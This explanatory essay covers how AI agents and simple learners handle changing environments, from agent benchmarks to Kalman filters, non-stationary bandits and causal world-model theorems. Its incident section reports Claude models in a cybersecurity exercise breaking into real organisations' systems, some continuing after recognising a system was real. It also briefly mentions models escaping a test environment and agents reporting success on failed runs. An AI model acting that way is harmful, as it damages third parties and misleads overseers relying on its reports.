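An agent without notes can still rely on outdated assumptions, because its weights reflect how software usually behaved in its training data. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using agents that type commands into a computer. They started from tasks that a model had solved and looked for an assumption behind each solution, such as that the agent can write to a certain folder. They then changed the environment to make the assumption false, without telling the agent, and kept the task only if it could still be solved another way.

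Seven models attempted three sets of tasks. After the changes, their average success rate fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent on the first set, from 63.6 to 37.6 on the second and from 56.2 to 39.8 on the third. Models that did well on the original tasks did not always adapt well. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5 to 61.9 per cent, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4 to 74.2.

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5 per cent of runs and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. These figures depend on how another language model, itself based on GPT-5.5, labelled each step.

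When Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed, the agents regained about 72 per cent of the success they had lost on the first set. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that an update notice barely helped. Xu and colleagues probably saw little benefit because they told the agent only that the service had been updated and where to read about it, so the agent still had to look up the changes. Their agents also had a successful example to copy.

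Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke the original solution, so their results show how well agents cope with disruptive changes, but not how often ordinary updates are disruptive.

Developers can prepare a model for change before they freeze its weights. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, partly on changed environments. Its success rate on new changed tasks rose to 29.5 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent after the same amount of training on unchanged environments. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested a similar approach on three simulated websites, each with six versions from different eras of the web. Agents that read the text of a page became brittle after training on a single version. Training on examples from several versions raised one small model's success rate from 20.4 to 37.7 per cent.

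### Software that changes during the task

In these experiments, agents encountered each change at the start of a task. In ordinary office software, other people also edit records while an agent is working. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that had read a value would still act on it after the value was changed in the underlying record.

In one clinic task, the agent had to book a suitable appointment, and the location of a session changed after the agent had seen it. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. It succeeded in 2 of 16 when the page included a reminder to verify the details and a link to the original record, and in 15 of 16 when the page displayed the current location.

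In a second task, the agent had to approve an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changed after the agent had read it. Opus 5 re-read the policy without prompting and got all 10 claims right. A related model, Claude Sonnet 5, got 1 of 10 right without help and 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy, though this gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for all the tests in the paper. The samples are small, but Opus 5 re-checked its information in one piece of software and not in the other.

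Checking takes time, and the world can change in the meantime. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a test built by researchers at Meta, has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone, where the clock keeps running while the model thinks. In one example, the agent has to message several colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied within three minutes. The best model overall, GPT-5 set to high reasoning, completed 42.1 per cent of all scenarios, 40.4 per cent of those that required adapting to new events, and none of those with time limits. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, it completed 34.4 per cent of the timed scenarios.

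With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 completed 5.2 per cent of the timed scenarios, but its score on tasks that mainly required a long series of correct actions dropped from 69.2 to 31.9 per cent. The models tested date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The trade-off applies to any agent, because the longer it thinks, the more time its surroundings have to change.

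*AdaExploreBench* (2026) measures how well agents recover when a rule they are learning by trial and error changes partway through the test. Among the six models that had learned enough to beat random guessing, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 percentage points right after the change, and at the end of the test it was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level. Re-testing things they had already tried may have helped agents notice the change. Qwen3.8-27B did this about five times per episode and recognised the change in 26 per cent of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B almost never did it and recognised the change in 6 per cent. The two models differ in many other ways, but within Qwen3.8-27B's results, more re-testing also went with better recognition.

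### Tests connected to real organisations

An agent's context can also describe the wrong environment from the start. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It had been giving its Claude models exercises that required them to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet reachable without either company knowing.

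The instructions did not limit where the models could search. In six runs, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The review followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models, by contrast, had used an internet connection that was open all along. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report had not noticed the unauthorised access.

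The main evidence about what the models believed is the reasoning they wrote down as they worked:

| Model | Runs | Stated belief about the setting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Eventually recognised that the system was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that one was real | Stopped |

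Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that the internet was not real, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for its secure connections, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic doesn't explain this error, but fixed weights are a plausible cause, since a model's training data stop before its release and the true date can then look wrong. Mythos 5 never reconsidered whether the internet was real. When real systems responded to its actions, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Its actions affected 15 systems, including one at a security company that the model had not known existed.

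The research model revised its conclusion after finding that the machine it had entered belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise. This was better evidence of where it was than a target that looked real. Designers deliberately make these simulations realistic, and if a real-looking company is as likely to appear in a simulation as on the internet, seeing one should not change an agent's estimate of where it is.

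Acting on a well-founded belief can still be too risky. If a model is 95 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and is right to be that sure, one in every 20 such attacks will still hit a real organisation. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 went further than was ideal, whatever the model believed. But it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models were pursuing their assigned task and had been given a false description of their surroundings.

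That reading is least certain for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says in its summary that when a model recognised a real system and continued, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs and doesn't explain why the model continued in the other two. A model's written reasoning may also not fully explain its actions. When Anthropic published its account, outsiders had little evidence to check it against. Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript within a week and said it would work to release more when it could. It was also still discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

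Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models stopped, which would fit a trend towards better behaviour in more advanced models, but says this would need more testing. The models had different exercises and came across different evidence, so nobody knows whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had found the unrelated account, or whether the research model would have carried on if it hadn't.

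## What a changing environment requires of an agent's design

The agents that kept using outdated field names gave old evidence too much weight. An agent can also give it too little, so that every random error in a new reading changes its estimate. For some simple kinds of change, a formula gives the best balance between old and new evidence.

### How fast to update

Suppose a gas detector measures its own baseline in clean air once a day. Between measurements the true baseline moves at random by an amount with variance q, and each measurement has a random error with variance r. Let P be the variance of the detector's forecast just before a measurement. The best new estimate moves from the forecast towards the reading by a fraction

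w = P/(P + r)

of the gap between them, which reduces the variance to Pr/(P + r). By the next day, drift has added q. In the long run the two effects balance, so P = Pr/(P + r) + q, and the positive solution is

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

This is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, the standard engineering method for tracking a moving quantity. If r is 1, the best weight on new data is about 0.10 for q = 0.01 and 0.62 for q = 1. With a weight of 0.10, a reading loses half its influence in about a week.

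If q is 0, the baseline never moves. A detector that starts with no information gives its nth reading a weight of 1/n, so its estimate is a plain average of the readings. The weight falls towards zero, and in this fixed universe the detector can in effect stop learning. With any drift, the weight and the error both level off above zero. At q = 0.01, years of readings leave the detector about as uncertain as ten or eleven readings of a fixed baseline would.

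The table gives the long-run variance of the estimate, just after a reading, if the designer picks one of these two weights and the baseline drifts at various rates:

| Drift variance q | Weight 0.10 | Weight 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 4.57 | 0.62 |

Updating too slowly is the worse mistake here. A detector that used only its latest reading would have a variance of 1, much lower than 4.57. q and r are also constant in the formula, so the designer still has to assume that the rate of drift doesn't change.

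A state that jumps between two values needs a different rule, the one that the delivery robot used for the market on its bridge. Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*, review how an ideal observer should judge which of two states holds when the state switches with probability h before each observation. If the odds for one state are L to 1, allowing for a possible switch changes them to

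((1 − h)L + h)/(hL + 1 − h),

and the next observation then multiplies the result. With h = 0.1, weak odds of 1.5 to 1 hardly change, while odds of 1,000 to 1 drop to about 9 to 1. The observer keeps all its evidence if h is 0 and uses only the latest observation if h is ½. When changes are rare, even an ideal observer reacts slowly to one, because a surprising observation is more likely to be noise.

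Animals can come close to this ideal. In one experiment that Kilpatrick and colleagues describe, rats had to tell which of two streams of clicks was faster, and the faster side switched unpredictably. After training, the rats on average discounted old clicks at nearly the best rate. An agent that doesn't know h has to estimate it as well.

### What change costs

Even the best learner does worse in a changing world. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, calculated how much worse for a bandit with K options, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1. They measure change by a variation budget V. For each round, one takes the largest change in any option's average reward, and the sum of these changes over all rounds must not exceed V. The rewards may drift or jump within that limit. Compared with an oracle that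 always picks the currently best option, the lowest regret that an agent can guarantee is of the order

(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

Dividing by T gives the average loss per round, which is proportional to the cube root of KV/T. Since V/T is the average change per round, the loss halves only if the world changes one-eighth as much per round. If V grows in proportion to T, the loss per round never shrinks, as with the tunnel whose condition depends on a nightly coin toss.

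The proof constructs a world that is as hard as the budget allows. With two options, a million rounds and a budget of 1, the rounds are split into 100 blocks of 10,000, and in each block one option, picked at random, is better by 0.01. An agent that tries both options 5,000 times can compare their averages only to within a random error of about 0.01, so by the time it can tell which is better, the block is nearly over. It loses on the order of 100 per block, or 10,000 in all. In a world that never changes, the worst-case loss would be on the order of the square root of the number of rounds, or 1,000.

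An agent loses much less reward if the same total amount of change happens all at once. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the best rate for this loss as √(KBT), for K options and B sudden changes over T rounds. With two options and one change in a million rounds, this is about 1,400. An agent can quickly notice that an option has gone from useless to perfect, but a hundred changes of 0.01 are very hard to detect. A designer therefore has to consider how suddenly the environment changes as well as how much.

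Besbes and colleagues' method restarts a standard learner at fixed intervals, discarding everything it has learned. Its guaranteed regret matches the best rate apart from a small factor that depends on the number of options. In simulations with a fixed budget, its regret grew roughly as T to the power of 0.70, close to the predicted two-thirds. When the budget grew as √T, the measured power was 0.92, further from the predicted 0.83.

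### Gradual forgetting and change-point detection

An agent can discard old data in two main ways. It can forget at a fixed rate, either by giving older rewards less weight or by using only a window of recent ones. Alternatively, it can keep all its data until a statistical test detects a change, then start again.

A designer who uses gradual forgetting has to choose a memory length in advance. For T rounds and B changes, Besson and colleagues cite a window of 2√(T ln T/B), or about 300 rounds when there are 10,000 rounds and four changes. The designer therefore has to know how many changes will come. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) avoids this by having a second bandit algorithm choose among window lengths as the agent runs. In its simulation where the total amount of change was unknown, this led to much lower regret than a sliding window without the second algorithm,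 though Besson and colleagues note that the approach doesn't reach the best possible rate for sudden changes.

Some change-point detectors require the designer to specify the smallest change worth detecting. One is the CUSUM test, which estimates an average from an initial sample, then adds up later deviations from it until the sum crosses a threshold. Another compares the two halves of a recent window. Besson and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test that does not require this setting. It compares how well the data fit one constant average with how well they fit two different averages, one before and one after some moment. Their regret guarantee is close to the best rate only when changes are few and large.

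A detector can test only the data that the agent collects. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved that an algorithm whose regret grows only as log T in a stationary world must have regret of at least the order T/log T in some world with sudden changes. For a million rounds, T/log T is around 70,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Such an algorithm keeps its regret low by rarely trying options that look inferior, so it doesn't notice when one of them becomes the best, like the robot that gave up on the bridge. An agent therefore has to keep trying every option. In the example with 10,000 rounds and four changes, Besson and colleagues' rule of thumb is to try each of the two options about once every 70 rounds. This extra exploration is unnecessary if all options change together, because the agent can then detect the change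 from whichever option it is using.

The best approach depends on the kind of change. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) reports that detection has done better in extensive simulations, and explains that a learner that restarts after a change can make full use of the stable period that follows. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that no window length gives a standard sliding-window method the best rate, even if at most one change can occur. A short window keeps discarding good data, while a long one keeps misleading data after the change.

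*Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits* (2022) notes that change-detection methods assume changes are well separated and large enough to detect. These methods may therefore never detect slow drift. Wei and Srivastava (2021) show in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that regular resets, a sliding window and gradual discounting all achieve the best rate when change is limited only by a variation budget, so a detector isn't necessary in that case.

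The gas detector can combine gradual updating with an alarm for sudden jumps. With q = 0.01, its forecast of the next reading has a standard deviation of 1.05 millivolts. If the baseline jumps by 5 millivolts, gradual updating alone takes about 23 days to remove nine-tenths of the error. An alarm set at four standard deviations would catch the jump on the first reading nearly four times in five, with about one false alarm in 16,000 readings. Gradual updating would still follow ordinary drift of 0.1 millivolts a day, which the alarm would miss. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) similarly separates learning from detection in bandit problems, pairing any suitable stationary learner with any suitable detector.

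### When correlation is enough

These rules determine how quickly an agent replaces old estimates, but they don't help it work out how a known change in one part of the world will affect the rest.

Suppose a sign by the delivery robot's depot is lit on half of all days. The bridge is crowded on 90 per cent of the days when the sign is lit and 10 per cent of the days when it is dark. The bridge gets the robot there on time only if it is clear, and the long way does so with probability 0.3. The robot needs only the correlation between the sign and the crowding to work out that it should take the long way when the sign is lit and the bridge when it is dark.

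Then the university leaves the sign on permanently. If a crowd sensor used to control the sign, the bridge is still clear on half of all days, so the robot should ignore the sign and take the bridge. If the sign draws the crowd by advertising a market, the bridge will now be clear on only 10 per cent of days, and the robot should take the long way. Both explanations fit the old data perfectly, so the robot can't work out which is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

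Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this idea into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the environment by a causal Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. A shift replaces a variable's value with some function of that value that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing the sign at "on". The agent knows which shift has happened and chooses a policy for the new conditions. If its regret is low for every such shift, and for random mixtures of them, then its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The reconstruction is exact for a perfect agent, and when regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it.

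The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects its utility only directly, not through other variables, and that no single policy is best in all conditions. It also assumes that whoever does the reconstruction knows the utility function and which variables exist. The result covers "almost all" environments but excludes finely tuned ones in which a variable happens to have no effect on average utility.

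### Reading a causal model from the robot's choices

The proof finds the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an experimenter turns the sign on by hand. With probability q, the experimenter does nothing else; otherwise, the experimenter also blocks the bridge with a crowd. The robot knows q but not which of the two has happened. If p is the chance that the bridge is clear when only the sign has been turned on by hand, the bridge works with probability qp. A perfect robot therefore switches from the long way to the bridge when qp reaches 0.3.

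If the robot switches at q = 0.6, then p must be 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The experimenter repeats the test with the sign forced off. If the robot again switches at 0.6, the sign has no effect on the crowd. If the sign did draw the crowd, p would be 0.9 with the sign off, and the robot would switch at one third. The experimenter never has to look at the bridge on an ordinary day. An imperfect robot gives a less precise estimate. If it accepts a regret of 0.05, it could switch anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, so the estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.6.

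With more variables, the proof repeats this step, starting with the direct causes of utility and working back through their causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find a good policy after any such shift.

For a designer, data matters as much as architecture. If the training records fit both explanations of the sign, no learning method can guarantee good performance when somebody fixes the sign. The agent needs records in which the sign changed independently of the crowd, permission to experiment, or a designer who tells it how the sign works.

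Low regret under every shift is a very demanding condition, and few agents need to meet it. The CartPole agent, for example, did well without the right value for gravity. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to learn less complete models. They also exclude shifts that add new variables, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that encounters something missing from its model, such as hail.

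A causal model may also make relearning faster. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared models of a single cause and effect, and found that the model whose arrow ran from cause to effect adapted much faster when an intervention changed the cause. For example, if the university lights the advertising sign more often, the causal model has to update only how often the sign is lit, because the sign's effect on the crowd has not changed.

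### Objections and extensions

An undated LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, praises the theorem but objects that its agent learns of a shift from outside the modelled world, whereas real agents have to discover one through their senses. One of the paper's authors agreed in a reply that this is unnatural, but argued that coping with an unannounced shift is strictly harder than coping with an announced one, so an agent that can do it must also have learned the model. That seems right for the theorem, but it doesn't explain how an agent could detect the shift.

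The other objection is that the theorem is about behaviour. An experimenter can reconstruct a causal graph from the agent's choices, but this doesn't show that the agent contains such a graph or consults it. The graph also uses the experimenter's variables. As the post points out, one could question the same person or language model about salt and blood pressure, or about diet and life expectancy, and reconstruct a different graph each time. Inspecting or repairing an agent's model would require more than this theorem provides.

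Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. If an agent can achieve goals made up of as many as n steps, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best agent, its policy determines each transition probability p to within

√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to have learned a model. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the transition probabilities never change and that every state can be reached from every other. It therefore shows what long tasks require in a fixed universe, but does not directly address adapting to a new one.

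*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to the problem of change. It allows hidden states, random choices and regret that is low only on average. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a series of actions. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but one comes from a period with a market on the bridge and the other from a period without one. If the robot's memory is the same after both, it has to bet the same way, and one of the bets will be bad. The bridge works with probability 0.9 in one case and 0.2 in the other, so both are at least 0.3 away from even odds. By Nayebi's formula, a robot with an average regret of 3 per cent can then confuse such histories in at most 8 per cent of the cases tested. Low regret therefore requires the robot to remember which conditions it is in, provided that the tests include both.

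Nayebi stresses that proviso because no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish conditions that nobody tests. Simple bets also don't reveal a full model. They show which outcome the agent should consider more likely, but not its probability. Recovering the probability takes a series of bets at different odds.

Other recent work studies how an agent could use such a model. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats unknown shifts as interventions and has the agent maintain a joint belief about the current state and which shift has occurred. It proves that the value of a belief keeps the mathematical form that standard POMDP planning methods rely on. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) sets up a comparison between language-model agents that use causal structure recovered from experiments, agents that are given the true structure, agents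 that rely on correlations or the order of events, and agents that have no world model. Such comparisons matter because the theorems show what information a capable agent must have, but not whether adding an explicit causal model is a good way to supply it.

### What each design option takes as fixed

A designer can choose among several responses to change, and each depends on something staying the same.

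| Option | What has to stay constant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for many conditions | The range of conditions | The CartPole agent coped with the wrong gravity but not with a steady wind |
| Adaptation | The pace of change, and feedback that reveals it | A gas classifier that trained on its own labels did not improve |
| Prediction of change | The rule by which the world changes | A matcher that knew its opponent's counting rule won every round |
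| Redundancy | The independence of failures | Ingenuity could replace its inclinometer but not its camera over bare sand |
| Stopping or asking for help | A safe place to stop and somebody free to answer | Waymo's cars waited in the road during the blackout |

The original bridge example shows how much these options can help. The bridge works with probability 0.9 without the market and 0.2 with it, the market is there half the time, and the long way works with probability 0.6. A robot that always takes the long way succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Now suppose the robot finds out after each trip whether the market was there, and the market comes or goes between trips with probability 0.1. If the robot takes the bridge only when the market was absent on the previous trip, it succeeds 71.5 per cent of the time. With a reliable market calendar, it would succeed 75 per cent of the time.

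Phoning the market office before every trip would also give a 75 per cent success rate. For a robot that already adapts, calling therefore adds at most 3.5 successes per 100 trips, and it isn't worthwhile if it delays more deliveries than that. If the market moved at random every night, knowing where it was yesterday would not help, and the adaptive robot would do no better than the one that always takes the long way. The calendar would remain just as useful until somebody changed the schedule without updating the calendar.

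An agent can combine these options, and combinations work best when the options rely on different assumptions. A robot with a calendar can check it against what it finds at the bridge and take the long way if the two disagree several times. A second calendar copied from the first would not help. When the agent's own actions cause the change, prediction also lets it influence that change, as the fashion company could by offering less of a popular item. Some machines, such as a helicopter in flight, can't stop safely, so their designers have to rely more on the other options.

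### Testing an agent that keeps learning

Adaptation makes an agent harder to test. If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This estimate applies to the policy that was tested, on tasks like those in the test. An agent that updates itself every night has a different policy the next morning, and repeating 3,000 tests a day is seldom practical.

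Freezing an agent keeps its policy the same, but its tasks can still change. The gas classifier's accuracy collapsed on later batches even though its weights hadn't changed, so its original test result, though correct, was no longer a useful guide to its performance. Continued learning can also make matters worse, as happened with the patrols that followed their own records. The operator therefore needs to recheck the agent whether or not it keeps learning.

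One solution is to test the learning rule instead of a single policy. The gas detector's estimate changes every day, but the formula that updates it doesn't, so a tester can run that formula on thousands of simulated histories with slow drift, jumps and faulty readings. Testing the learning rule is much harder for a neural network that changes all its weights. The test also has to run long enough to catch late failures. Standard PPO, for instance, would have passed a test that stopped after the first few million steps, before its gait on constant ground collapsed. The test should also include changes partway through, so that the tester can measure how long the agent takes to recover.

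Another way is to let a copy of the agent learn while a frozen version does the work. At intervals, the operator tests the copy on old and recent tasks, and replaces the working version only if the copy passes. The policy in use is then one that has been tested, but updates are delayed. If releases are monthly and the world changes a week after one, the agent is out of date for about three weeks. To shorten the delay, a designer can let a few numbers, such as a sensor's baseline, update immediately within tested limits and hold other changes for the next release.

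The tracking formula gives a rough idea of how often to check. With q = 0.01 and r = 1, the gas detector's baseline estimate has a variance of about 0.10 after a measurement, and the variance grows by 0.01 a day without new measurements. If the operator can tolerate a variance of 0.25, the next check is due after 15 days. With q = 1, even daily measurements would leave the variance at 0.62, so the operator would need a better instrument or more frequent checks. Hurst and colleagues' calibration schedule for a network of sensors follows the same reasoning.

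Monitoring between tests can catch changes that arrive before the next test, but it is slow to detect small ones. If an agent's failure rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent and the operator accepts about one false alarm per 10,000 tasks, a CUSUM test will take roughly 2,400 tasks to detect the rise, by the usual approximation. It would detect a rise to 10 per cent after about 60 tasks. These figures assume that the operator learns promptly and correctly which tasks failed. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the agents reported success in nearly every failed run, so an operator who relied on their reports would have missed nearly all the failures.

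It therefore helps to monitor the assumptions directly, as well as the results. Waymo's alert on requests for help, Ingenuity's count of visual features and a gas detector's reference sample all do this. The joint exercises San Francisco proposed would also test the people and phone lines the cars depend on.

An alarm is useful only if the operator has decided beforehand what to do when it goes off. Restoring the last version that passed its tests is a sensible response to a bad update. It doesn't help if the world has changed, because the old version passed its tests under the old conditions. In that case, the operator has to restrict the agent to tasks that the change hasn't affected, or take it out of service until a new version passes.
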